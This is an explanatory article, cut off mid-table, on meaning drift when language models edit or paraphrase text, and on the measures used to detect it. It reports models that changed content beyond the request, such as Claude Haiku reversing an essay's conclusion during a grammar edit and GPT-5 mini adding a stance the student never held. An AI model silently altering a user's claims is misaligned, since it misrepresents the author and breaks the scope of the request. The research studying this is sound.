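# How language models change the meaning of texts they are asked to edit or paraphrase

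## What does it mean for an edit to change the meaning of a text?

Many people edit their writing with chat models, which are computer programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text. They ask the model to correct the grammar in an email, reword a paragraph of an essay or make a report easier to read. Meaning drift is any difference in meaning between the source text (the text the user provides) and the rewrite (the model's version) that the user did not ask for. For example, the rewrite may make a cautious claim firmer or add a detail that the author never wrote.

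Small changes of this kind matter partly because they reach so many people. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) say that over a billion people use large language models each week, most commonly for help with writing.

### How a chat model edits

A raw language model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example instructions with suitable responses, and on ratings of its answers from people or automatic systems. The resulting instruction-tuned model responds to "fix the typos in this" by fixing the typos instead of adding another sentence.

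When asked to correct one misspelt word on a page, an instruction-tuned model normally writes out the whole page again, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a human copy-editor changes only that word. The model has to reproduce even the sentences that need no correction, and it can change their wording as it does so. In *EDITEVAL*, a set of standard tests for editing by language models, Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024) contrast this single pass with human revision, in which a writer makes many small changes, each for a particular reason.

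### What the user has asked for

Whether a rewrite is good depends on the request, so any account of drift has to start with what the user asked for. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues test seven kinds of request. The narrowest is fluency, which means correcting spelling and grammar. Someone who asks for it expects the model to keep every claim and nearly every word. Requests for clarity or coherence allow more changes to phrasing and to the links between sentences, but none to the claims.

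A paraphrase may change every word as long as it keeps the content. For this task, the researchers took a collection of sentence pairs scored for similarity and kept only the pairs with the maximum score of 5. They treat simplification as nearly the same task, except that the output must also be simpler than the input. It is less settled how much content a simplification may drop, and the benchmark includes two collections of simplified sentences that differ on this. The people who wrote the simplifications in TurkCorpus could not delete content or split sentences, while those who wrote the ones in ASSET could make a much wider range of edits. A user who types "simplify this" doesn't specify which set of rules to follow.

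Some requests ask for a change of meaning. Neutralising a text means removing its slant. In the benchmark's example, a sentence calls Barack Obama "an excellent president", and the edit is to delete "excellent" because it breaks Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The same deletion would be drift if the user had asked for a spelling check. Updating a text means adding new facts, but the benchmark bases these on reference documents supplied with the request, so that a reader can trace each new statement to a source other than the model.

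Requests to change style are harder to define, which is partly why Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues left style edits out of their benchmark. They also had few examples. Tone and content are difficult to separate in these edits. A user who asks for a more confident cover letter has presumably accepted losing some uses of "I think" and "perhaps", but a user who asks for a friendlier medical leaflet has not agreed to lose "may cause drowsiness".

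Expansion gives the model the most freedom. It is one of five kinds of revision that Abdulhai and colleagues modelled on what people in their user study did with a chat model. The others are general improvement, minimal edits, grammar correction and the completion of unfinished essays. They define expansion as elaborating on ideas already in the text, so the model may add content but should keep what was there. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to expand a student's opening paragraph on self-driving cars. The student had joked that the technology might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. The rewrite dropped the joke, added a remark about the "complex dual potential" of the cars, and shortened the paragraph from 70 words to 56.

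### Five ways to get it wrong

An invented sentence of 20 words makes the possible failures easier to see:

> The new bus lane may have slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, but the council should keep it until spring.

In the examples below, the author asks only for a paraphrase or a grammar check. Each rewrite keeps most of the original wording so that a single failure is easy to see.

| Failure | Rewrite | Effect |
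|---|---|---|
| Addition | The new bus lane may have slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, *where loading bays are scarce*, but the council should keep it until spring. | The author now makes a claim about loading bays. |
| Omission | The new bus lane may have slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, but the council should keep it. | The time limit has gone, and the author seems to back the lane for good. |
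| Substitution | The new bus lane may have slowed *traffic* on Mill Street, but the council should keep it until spring. | A problem for shops has become a problem for every driver. |
| Certainty shift | The new bus lane *has* slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, but the council should keep it until spring. | A possibility has become a fact. |
| Stance shift | The new bus lane may have slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, *and* the council should *consider whether to* keep it until spring. | A recommendation has become an open question. |

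These categories overlap. Addition, omission and substitution describe changes to the words, while certainty and stance describe changes to what the author is committed to, and one edit can make both kinds of change. A model that shortens "may have slowed" to "slowed" omits words and also makes the claim more certain. Two studies that label such cases differently will report different totals for the same rewrites.

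Entailment gives a stricter way to define when two texts mean the same thing. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A source text and a perfect paraphrase entail each other. If the rewrite adds information, it still entails the source, but the source no longer entails the rewrite. If the rewrite only leaves out a plain detail, such as "on Mill Street" in the bus lane sentence, the source still entails the rewrite, but the rewrite no longer entails the source.

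Leaving out a qualification is more serious, because it can commit the author to a stronger claim. For example, a model might shorten "the council should keep it until spring" to "the council should keep it". If the rewrite is read as a recommendation without a time limit, it does not follow from the source. Losing "until", "some" or "in mice" can therefore do as much damage as inventing a fact.

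A single rewrite can contain several failures at once. Abdulhai and colleagues print an edit by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, of the closing lines of another student essay on self-driving cars. They had asked for a grammar revision, which they define as fixing surface errors without changing content. The student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". The edit drops "perhaps", adds the condition that the country is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", and reverses the comparison to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The reversal also undermines the argument, because if the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, the country has no obvious reason to wait. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such changes occur.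 The models in this experiment also received an expert's comments on each draft along with the instruction, which may have encouraged them to change the content.

### Changing too much without changing the meaning

It is tempting to treat the amount of rewriting as a sign of how far the meaning has moved, but the two can come apart completely. Suppose the author of the bus lane sentence had typed "delivereis" and asked for a spelling check. A model might return this:

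> Although the new bus lane on Mill Street may have delayed deliveries to shops, the council ought to leave it in place until spring.

The edit keeps all of the author's claims but hardly any of the author's phrasing. This is over-editing, which means changing more of the text than the request requires. The minimal edit, the smallest change that carries out the request, would have swapped two letters. Even when over-editing preserves the meaning, the author has to reread the whole text to check.

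Meaning can also drift without any over-editing. Suppose the author had written "The new bus lane may has slowed shop deliveries". An editor can correct the grammar by changing "has" to "have" or by deleting "may". Either edit affects only one word, but deleting "may" turns the author's suspicion into a statement of fact. An instruction to change as little as possible would not have prevented this.

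### Faithful to the text, or true of the world

Faithfulness is a rewrite's agreement with the source text, and factuality is its agreement with the world. A rewrite can have either without the other. If loading bays really are scarce on Mill Street, the addition in the table is true, but it is still an unsupported addition, a statement in the rewrite that the source text neither contains nor implies. The author may know nothing about loading bays and be unable to tell a councillor where the claim came from.

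An edit can change the meaning of a text even when it makes the text more accurate. If a pupil's essay calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a faithful grammar correction leaves the mistake in place. If a model changes the name to Canberra without comment, a teacher who reads the essay will conclude that the pupil knew the answer. The same unmentioned correction would be worse in a witness statement or an interview transcript, because those documents are valuable as records of what a person said.

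The vocabulary comes from research on automatic summarising. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Joshua Maynez and colleagues defined hallucinations as content in a summary that the source document does not support, and divided them into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, for instance by attributing one company's profits to another. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain, though that material may be true.

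Most of the failures in the table fit this scheme. The loading bays are an extrinsic hallucination, and the swap of "traffic" for "shop deliveries" comes close to an intrinsic one. The scheme doesn't cover omission, because a summary has to leave things out. But nobody who asks for a grammar check expects to lose a clause, so a method for finding hallucinations in summaries will miss omissions if researchers apply it unchanged to editing.

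### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and both documents mention editing.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October) gives the more explicit rule. When asked to "transform" a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, the model "should not change any aspects of the text" that neither the user nor the developer of the application asked it to change. Either can override this default with an explicit instruction.

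OpenAI illustrates the rule with computer code. A developer asks the model to add type annotations (labels for the kind of data each variable holds) to a short function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function has a probable bug, because it starts its search from zero and so returns zero for a list of positive numbers. If the output is to go straight into another program, OpenAI wants the model to add the labels, leave the bug alone and make no comment, and it counts silently fixing the bug as a violation. The acceptable answer also changes a 0 to 0.0, but only to be consistent with the new labels. In a conversation with a person, the model should still leave the bug in the code, but add a note below it about the problem and a possible fix.

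Applied to prose, this approach would leave "Sydney" in the pupil's essay and put the correction in a separate comment. That avoids the conflict between faithfulness and factuality, but only when there is someone to read the comment. In an automated pipeline that accepts only the edited text, the model has to leave the error in.

OpenAI has since updated the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on transforming text, but each update also included small edits that the notes do not itemise.

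Anthropic's guidance relies more on judgement than on a rule. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so making "substantive edits to content" would be too liberal. Their position on errors outside the request is close to OpenAI's, since they want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily to fix them.

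For a grammar check, the two approaches give the same result. They are less help with requests like "simplify this" or "make this better". OpenAI's rule works only if the model can tell which aspects of the text the user wanted to change, and a vague request doesn't specify them. Askell and colleagues would have Claude choose the most plausible interpretation. That may be the best anyone can do, but a user who doesn't compare the two texts line by line won't find out if the model guessed wrong. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidance, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

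## How is a change of meaning measured?

A person can check one rewrite by reading it alongside the source, but measuring how often a model changes the meaning requires comparing hundreds or thousands of pairs. Most researchers therefore use programs that score each pair. Some programs count changed words, while others estimate whether one text follows from the other, so the same rewrite can score well with one program and badly with another.

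An invented sentence and two rewrites of it show the differences:

> Source: The drug may reduce relapse in some adults.
>
> Rewrite A: The drug reduces relapse in adults.
>
> Rewrite B: In some adults the drug may reduce relapse.

Suppose the author asked for a paraphrase. Rewrite A turns a possibility into a fact and extends it from some adults to adults in general. Rewrite B moves a phrase to the front without changing the claim. A good measure should therefore detect a change of meaning in A but not in B.

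### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Long texts have more words to change, so researchers usually normalise the count, which means dividing it by the length of the source:

> normalised edit distance = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ words in the source

The source has eight words. Ignoring capital letters, reaching A takes three edits: delete "may", replace "reduce" with "reduces" and delete "some". The score is therefore 3/8, or 0.375. Reaching B takes six edits because the formula has no operation for moving a phrase. The three words "in some adults" must be deleted from the end and inserted at the start. That gives 6/8, or 0.75, so the harmless rewrite scores twice as high as the harmful one.

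Some variants do allow moves. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that counts reordering a block of words as an edit. If a move counts as one edit, B scores only 1/8. But "The drug *will* reduce relapse in some adults" also scores 1/8, even though its one replaced word changes a possibility into a certainty.

*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) applies the basic formula to whole collections, dividing total edits by total original words. The result can exceed 100% when a rewrite adds more text than the original contained. The paper also reports how much of the original survives word for word. By that measure, A and B both score 62.5%, since each keeps five of the eight words in unbroken stretches. The paper notes that a good revision may have to rewrite much of a document, so neither a high nor a low figure is better in itself.

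Edit distance measures over-editing. It shows how much text the author has to check again, but barely indicates whether the meaning of that text has changed.

### Word distributions

Another approach ignores word order and compares vocabulary. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose study of edited student essays appeared in the previous section, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for this. The program counts the words in each text and turns the counts into proportions, P for the source and Q for the rewrite. It then averages the two into a mixture M and calculates how far each text lies from that mixture:

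> JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of proportions. It multiplies each word's proportion in the text by the logarithm of the ratio of that proportion to the word's proportion in the mixture, then adds up the results. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 for identical word proportions to 1 for texts with no words in common.

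Each of the source's eight words has a proportion of 1/8, and each of A's six has 1/6. The two texts share five words. "May", "reduce" and "some" occur only in the source, and "reduces" only in A. The formula gives A a divergence of about 0.28. B contains exactly the same words as the source, so its divergence is 0.

This seems right, but it depends on the example. "Some adults may reduce the drug in relapse" uses the same eight words and also scores 0, though it describes patients cutting their dose. "This medicine might make recurrence less likely among certain grown-ups" is a fair paraphrase but scores 1, the maximum. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is most useful alongside edit distance. A high edit distance with a divergence near zero, as in B, means the model rearranged the author's words without replacing them.

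### Embeddings

To recognise a paraphrase in new words, a program needs some representation of what words mean. Zhang and colleagues show that two older measures, based on matching words, score "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars".

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts with similar content close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

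> cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides that sum by the embeddings' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. To get a yes-or-no answer, researchers choose a threshold and accept every pair that scores above it.

Topic dominates the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this insensitivity to negation partly to the usual definition of similarity, which rests mainly on topic. *Training for Compositional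 Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that a similarity threshold should reject, such as swapping subject and object or attaching an adjective to a different noun.

The exact score for the drug sentences would depend on the embedding model. But A still mentions the drug, the relapse and the adults, and has lost only two short words, so a threshold loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases would probably accept A too.

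Embeddings can also show the direction of a change. Abdulhai and colleagues embed each essay before and after revision, reduce the embeddings to two dimensions and draw an arrow from the first point to the second. If a model moves many different essays the same way, the arrows point in the same direction, a pattern that no single cosine score could show. Someone still has to read the essays to tell whether they now share an opinion or only a formal style.

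#### BERTScore

BERTScore, the measure that Zhang and colleagues propose, compares tokens instead of whole texts. An older language model called BERT, or one of its relatives, gives each token an embedding that takes account of the surrounding words. For every token in one text, the program finds the most similar token in the other and records the cosine. Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to compare a machine's translation with a human one. To study editing, the source can take the place of the human translation:

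> recall = average best match for each token in the source
>
> precision = average best match for each token in the rewrite
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low recall suggests that something from the source is missing, and low precision suggests that the rewrite contains something new. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that the best matches in A for "may" and "some" each score 0.60, and that every other word's best match scores 0.95. Precision is then 0.95, while recall is (6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60) ÷ 8, or about 0.86. The lower recall correctly suggests an omission.

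In a longer text, the gap is too small to notice. If the same two words are missing from a 400-word report, recall is 0.948. An optional weighting makes this worse because it gives rare words more influence on the score, on the theory that they carry more of the meaning, and "may" and "some" are among the most common words in English.

Raw scores also tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences, and rescale each score to (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), so that unrelated texts score near zero. This makes the numbers easier to read without changing which rewrite scores higher.

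### Entailment in both directions

Many changes of meaning are asymmetrical. Entailment can capture this asymmetry, but similarity can't because it is symmetrical. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines one text as entailing another if someone who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is true. It treats paraphrase as entailment in both directions.

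To test for a change of meaning automatically, researchers use a classifier that takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For longer texts, a common method compares every sentence of the output with every sentence of the source, keeps the highest support score for each output sentence and averages the results. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and a summary that says the Knicks beat the Bucks. The summary gets a support score of 0.03 from the first source sentence and 0.08 from the second, even though the second is irrelevant to who won. The method keeps the higher score, so the summary's final score is 0.08 and it fails.

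The order of the two texts matters. If the drug reduces relapse in adults, then it may reduce relapse in some adults, so A entails the source. The source does not entail A, because a drug that may help some adults may also help none. A program that checks whether the source entails the rewrite will therefore reject A, but it will pass A if the two texts are accidentally swapped.

(This takes "may" to mean "it is possible that" and "some" to mean "at least some". In conversation people often hear "may, but we don't know" and "some, but not all", and on that reading A and the source don't entail each other at all.)

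Running the test both ways helps to identify the kind of change:

| Rewrite | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In some adults the drug may reduce relapse. (B) | Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| The drug, a daily tablet, may reduce relapse in some adults. | No | Yes | Addition |
| The drug may reduce relapse. | Yes | No | Omission |
| The drug may reduce pain in some adults. | No | No | Substitution |
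| The drug reduces relapse in adults. (A) | No | Yes | Stronger claim |

A is shorter than the source but has the same pattern as an addition, because the words it lost were qualifications. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) uses these patterns to control a paraphrasing system, so a user can ask for a version that says the same as the source, less, or more.

Real classifiers don't always give the results shown in the table. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses two-way entailment to group answers with the same meaning and reports that the test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which the test treats two correct descriptions of heating ice as different in meaning because they give the information in a different order. A classifier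 with that weakness might reject B.

People don't always follow the strict definition either. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a collection of sentence pairs in which only 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases had entailment in both directions. Another 28% had it in one direction, and 8% had none.

#### Why simplification needs a looser test

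Suppose the source also described how the drug acts on the brain, and a patient asked for a simpler version. A helpful rewrite might drop the mechanism and add "A relapse is when an illness comes back." The patient would get what they wanted, but entailment would fail in both directions, because the source doesn't contain the definition and the rewrite doesn't contain the mechanism.

*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), which presents a scheme for grading simplifications edit by edit, counts both useful additions and deletions of unnecessary or complicated ideas as legitimate. It calls the additions elaboration and the deletions generalisation. Deciding which ideas are unnecessary is difficult. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), which treats each text as a set of facts, points out that a fact's importance depends on the reader and the purpose. For example,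 a patient may prefer a text that leaves out how a drug works, but a pharmacist might need that information.

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) suggests thinking in terms of precision and recall rather than a single verdict. Precision is the fraction of the rewrite's content that appears in the source, and recall is the fraction of the source's content that is kept in the rewrite. Researchers can then tolerate some loss of recall while watching for unsupported additions. They still need both numbers because, as *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) warns, a measure of precision alone can stay high even when the model has removed too much.

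### Questions and answers

Question-answering checks break a text into smaller pieces and test each piece separately. Fabbri and colleagues divide the method into steps:

1. Select possible answers from the output, usually names and noun phrases.
2. Have a model write a question for each answer.
3. Have another model answer the question using only the source.
4. Compare the two answers, and average the scores over all questions.

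From the basketball summary, the program selects "the Bucks" and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" The answer it finds in the source is "the Rockets", so the overlap score is only 0.20. If the source contains no answer, the question scores zero, so the method also catches unsupported additions. The researchers discard questions that the output itself can't answer, since a badly written question would lower the score unfairly.

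The questions miss the word "may" in the drug example, because it is neither a name nor a noun phrase. The answers taken from Rewrite A are "the drug", "relapse" and "adults". The first two match the answers found in the source. When the question is in whom relapse falls, the source answer is "some adults" instead of "adults", and a common measure of word overlap scores that at 0.67. The average is still fairly high, at 0.89.

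Questions based on the rewrite also can't reveal what the rewrite left out. *QuestEval* (2021) therefore adds questions written from the source and answered from the summary. *InfoLossQA* (2024) focuses on losses, and its instructions ask for a question and answer for each piece of information that a simplification omitted or blurred. The questions aren't limited to nouns, and blurring could include the change from "some adults" to "adults".

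For plain-language medical texts, *PlainQAFact* (2025) separates sentences that simplify the source from those that add an explanation, then checks them against retrieved outside knowledge. This avoids penalising an added explanation that is correct, such as a definition of relapse. It also means that part of the test measures whether the text is true rather than whether it is faithful to the source, so the method would suit a patient leaflet better than a witness statement.

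### Checking one claim at a time

Several tools combine entailment with the idea of testing small pieces. AlignScore, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A trained model scores how well each chunk supports each sentence. The program keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them:

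> score = average over output sentences of (highest support from any source chunk)

An average score can hide a serious error. If 19 sentences in a rewrite score 0.98 and one invented sentence scores 0.05, the average is still 0.93. Small changes in format can also affect the score. Wang and colleagues saw the score for a correct sentence fall from 0.98 to 0.02 when they wrote "2000" instead of "2,000".

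*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model that classifies each sentence as supported or unsupported by a source text. The model gives the sentence a score, and the sentence counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. Claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention both count as unsupported.

A single sentence can contain several claims, which researchers call atomic facts. In the paper's example, a summary reports that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That sentence contains four atomic facts, one for each group's view of each problem. The expert in the source interview agreed with the airlines about weather but not about labour. Three of the facts are therefore supported, but the claim that experts disagree about weather is not, which makes the whole sentence unsupported.

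MiniCheck found that a checker with suitable training can check every fact in a sentence without a language model first splitting the sentence into separate facts. The training data included documents written by GPT-4 in which each fact needed two separate sentences to support it. These were paired with versions that left out one of the two sentences and so no longer supported the claim.

That is an advantage for studying edits, because splitting a text into facts is itself a kind of rewriting. A model that splits "The drug may reduce relapse in some adults" could drop the "may". If the model keeps it, a claim check handles the example well. The source doesn't support "The drug reduces relapse", so A fails, and B passes. But the check would also pass "The drug may reduce relapse", which omits "in some adults", because it detects only unsupported claims. To find omissions, researchers have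 to test each claim in the source against the rewrite.

Newer checkers answer the same basic question with new methods. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model to write brief reasoning before it answers yes or no. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) returns to splitting a claim into parts, and puts each part to models from different companies as a closed question. A fixed rule then combines the answers, starting from even odds and limiting how far any one answer can move the result. The system counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a standard set of claims, it scores about as well as the best single model, but it also stores every answer, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed.

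### A model as judge

A simpler option is to ask a language model to compare the two texts, though the wording of the request matters. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) instructs the model, "Do not fact-check the source against outside knowledge." Without such an instruction, a model trained on medical papers that support the drug might accept A because the stronger claim is true.

The order of the texts can also affect the verdict. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a judge to compare how certain two texts sound. They don't tell the judge which text is the original, and they run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge chooses from a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers keep the milder answer if the two runs agree on the direction of the difference but not its size, and treat the pair as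 a tie if the directions are opposite.

When one source has many rewrites, grading each text separately would take less work than comparing each rewrite with the source, but it can miss small shifts. A source and its rewrite may both get high marks for certainty even though the rewrite is plainly firmer. A judge who sees the two side by side only has to notice, for example, that the rewrite has dropped the word "may".

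Researchers can ask a judge about certainty, stance, missing facts or overall meaning, but the answer covers only what they ask about. A judge asked to compare certainty may not report that the rewrite has added "a daily tablet".

A judge can also pass a text simply because it has hardly changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text without changing its meaning, therefore reports edit distance next to the judge's verdict. A high rate of "same meaning" verdicts is impressive only if the wording really changed. The paper also considered using cosine similarity to measure the change in wording, but it rose and fell with the judge's verdicts and so added little information.

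### Structured fields

A program can identify parts of many documents without understanding prose in general. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document, from recipes to accounting ledgers. Each program converts the document into labelled fields and then compares the fields.

A recipe becomes a list of ingredients with quantities and units, a list of steps and a list of tips. The overall score is a weighted sum:

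> similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams in a recipe lowers the score sharply, although it alters only one character. Changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the score. Edit distance would wrongly rate the first change as the smallest of the three.

The drug sentence could be split into four fields of equal weight: the treatment (the drug), the effect (less relapse), the certainty (possible) and the group (some adults). A matches on two of the four and scores 0.5, while B scores 1. The gap is this clear only because the fields cover the errors A makes. Without a field for certainty, A would match on two of three and score 0.67, and a rewrite that lost only "may" would score 1. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't detect errors in anything it fails to parse. An argumentative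 essay, whose meaning depends on how its sentences connect, has few obvious fields.

### Round trips

The measures described so far compare the source with a rewrite that is supposed to differ from it, so they have to separate requested changes from unrequested ones. In a round-trip test, researchers ask the model for an edit and then for its inverse, which should restore the original text. This avoids the problem, because any meaningful difference that remains is an error.

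Laban and colleagues use the method on an accounting ledger, among other documents. They ask a model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then ask it to merge the files back into one in order of date. Each request goes to the model in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. If s is the source and ŝ is the text that comes back, the score is:

> reconstruction score = similarity(s, ŝ)

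The similarity function here is their parser, but any of the measures above could replace it. Researchers can also chain several round trips and compare the final text with the original to see whether errors accumulate.

With the drug sentence, the first request might be to move the group of patients to the front, and the second to move it back. A perfect model produces B and then the source, so its final output has an edit distance of zero from the source. Suppose the model drops "may" along the way and returns "The drug reduces relapse in some adults." The normalised edit distance from the source is 2/8, or 0.25, and this time a score above zero does indicate a problem.

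With this method, a model that ignores both requests and returns the text unchanged gets a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues had to check separately that the models were attempting the edits. The score also doesn't show which of the two steps caused an error. In principle, the second step could repair a mistake made in the first, although the researchers consider that unlikely.

More importantly for ordinary editing, many requests have no clear inverse. Nobody can undo a grammar correction without knowing which mistakes the author made, and a request to "improve the style" can be satisfied in many ways. Round trips therefore work better for reorganising and converting documents than for polishing prose.

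The table matches each measure to the failures it can detect when it works as intended.

| Measure | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised edit distance | Over-editing | Changes of meaning that take only a word or two |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Over-editing that replaces the author's vocabulary | Changes made by reordering the same words |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Large additions, omissions or changes of topic | Negation, swapped roles, certainty shifts |
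| BERTScore | Additions (low precision) and omissions (low recall) in short texts | Single words in long texts |
| Entailment, source to rewrite | Additions, substitutions, claims made stronger | Omissions of plain detail, claims made weaker |
| Entailment in both directions | All five failures, including stance shifts | Whether the user wanted the change, as in simplification |
| Questions written from the rewrite | Additions and substitutions of names, numbers and things | Omissions, certainty shifts |
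| Questions written from the source | Omissions and substitutions | Additions, certainty shifts |
| Claim-by-claim checks (AlignScore, MiniCheck) | Additions, substitutions, claims made stronger | Omissions, unless the roles are reversed |
| Pairwise model judge | Whichever failure the question asks about | Failures the question leaves out |
| Structured fields | Any failure that alters a field | Anything outside the fields |
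| Round trips | Additions, omissions and substitutions that survive the return | Errors that the return repairs; edits with no inverse |

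## Does a model asked only to correct grammar leave the rest alone?

According to the abstract of a study that Abdulhai and colleagues published in March 2026, models that receive expert feedback and are asked only for grammar edits still change a text "in a way that significantly alters its semantic meaning". A vague request can't explain this, because asking a chat model to correct an essay's grammar gives it hardly any reason to change what the essay says.

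Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion. Research on automatic grammar correction, which predates chat models, is clearer about needless edits but rarely measures changes in meaning.

### The essays and the instructions

*ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of essays for studying how people revise. Eighty-six university students each argued for or against self-driving cars, in the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper. According to *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021), the students wrote a first draft at home. A few days later they received an expert's comments on the quality of their argument and the structure of their essay, and wrote a second draft in response. They wrote both drafts before ChatGPT was released, so the second drafts show how people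 revise without a model.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own second drafts. All three are small, fast models, and none was its developer's strongest at the time. (The charts label the Claude model 3.5 Haiku, while the sample essays label it Haiku 4.5.)

The prompt for a grammar edit was "Revise this essay for grammar," and the prompt for a general revision was "Revise the essay." The researchers describe a third category, minimal edits, as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt printed in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That limits the length of the essay but not the changes, and the word "rewrite" encourages the model to make many. Results under this label therefore can't show whether models ignore a request for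 minimal edits, only what they do when asked for a rewrite of similar length.

### How far the essays moved

On the researchers' map of embeddings, the arrows from the students' first drafts to their second drafts are short and point in many directions. The arrows from the first drafts to the models' versions are long and mostly point the same way, towards an area with no student essays.

The charts also give the size of each shift, presumably the average length of the arrows. For the similar-length rewrite with expert comments, it was 0.225 for Claude Haiku, 0.294 for GPT-5 mini and 0.312 for Gemini. When the models were asked to expand the essays, it was 0.199, 0.383 and 0.354 respectively. Claude Haiku shifted the essays slightly more when asked to keep them a similar length than when asked to expand them.

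The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On the Jensen-Shannon scale from 0 to 1, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which altered the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 for general revisions. GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

The models also made the prose more formal and less personal. In the similar-length rewrites, adjective use rose by 40% to 87% and pronoun use fell by 31% to 56%. When the students revised, the use of each part of speech typically changed by no more than 5%. In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more words from a list of positive terms, but also 24% to 38% more from a list of negative ones.

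These figures show that the models rewrote heavily. They are weaker evidence that the meaning changed, because an embedding responds to style as well as content. Nor do the students' short arrows prove that their arguments stayed the same. In a first draft, one student weighed both sides and ended up wary of self-driving cars. In the second, the student argued outright against popularising them, and added that they would make travellers less mindful and destroy jobs in transport. Most of the old sentences survive word for word, so an embedding of the whole essay would probably shift only modestly, even though the argument changed substantially.

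The same essay also provides some of the best evidence for the researchers' concern. When asked for a general revision of the first draft, GPT-5 mini kept the student's wariness but added that the student supports "the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". The student had not written this and later argued the opposite. The request allowed changes to the content, but the model had no information about which way the student wanted to take the argument.

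Abdulhai and colleagues believe the models generally pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples, and don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

### Grammar edits with and without expert comments

The researchers included the expert's comments with every type of request, partly because they expected the comments to make the models' revisions less alike. But a human assistant who was asked to correct grammar and also given a page of notes on the draft's argument might reasonably try to fix the argument too.

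The appendix repeats the experiment without the comments. This table gives the average vocabulary divergence from the student's first draft:

| Model | Grammar edit with comments | Grammar edit without comments | Similar-length rewrite with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
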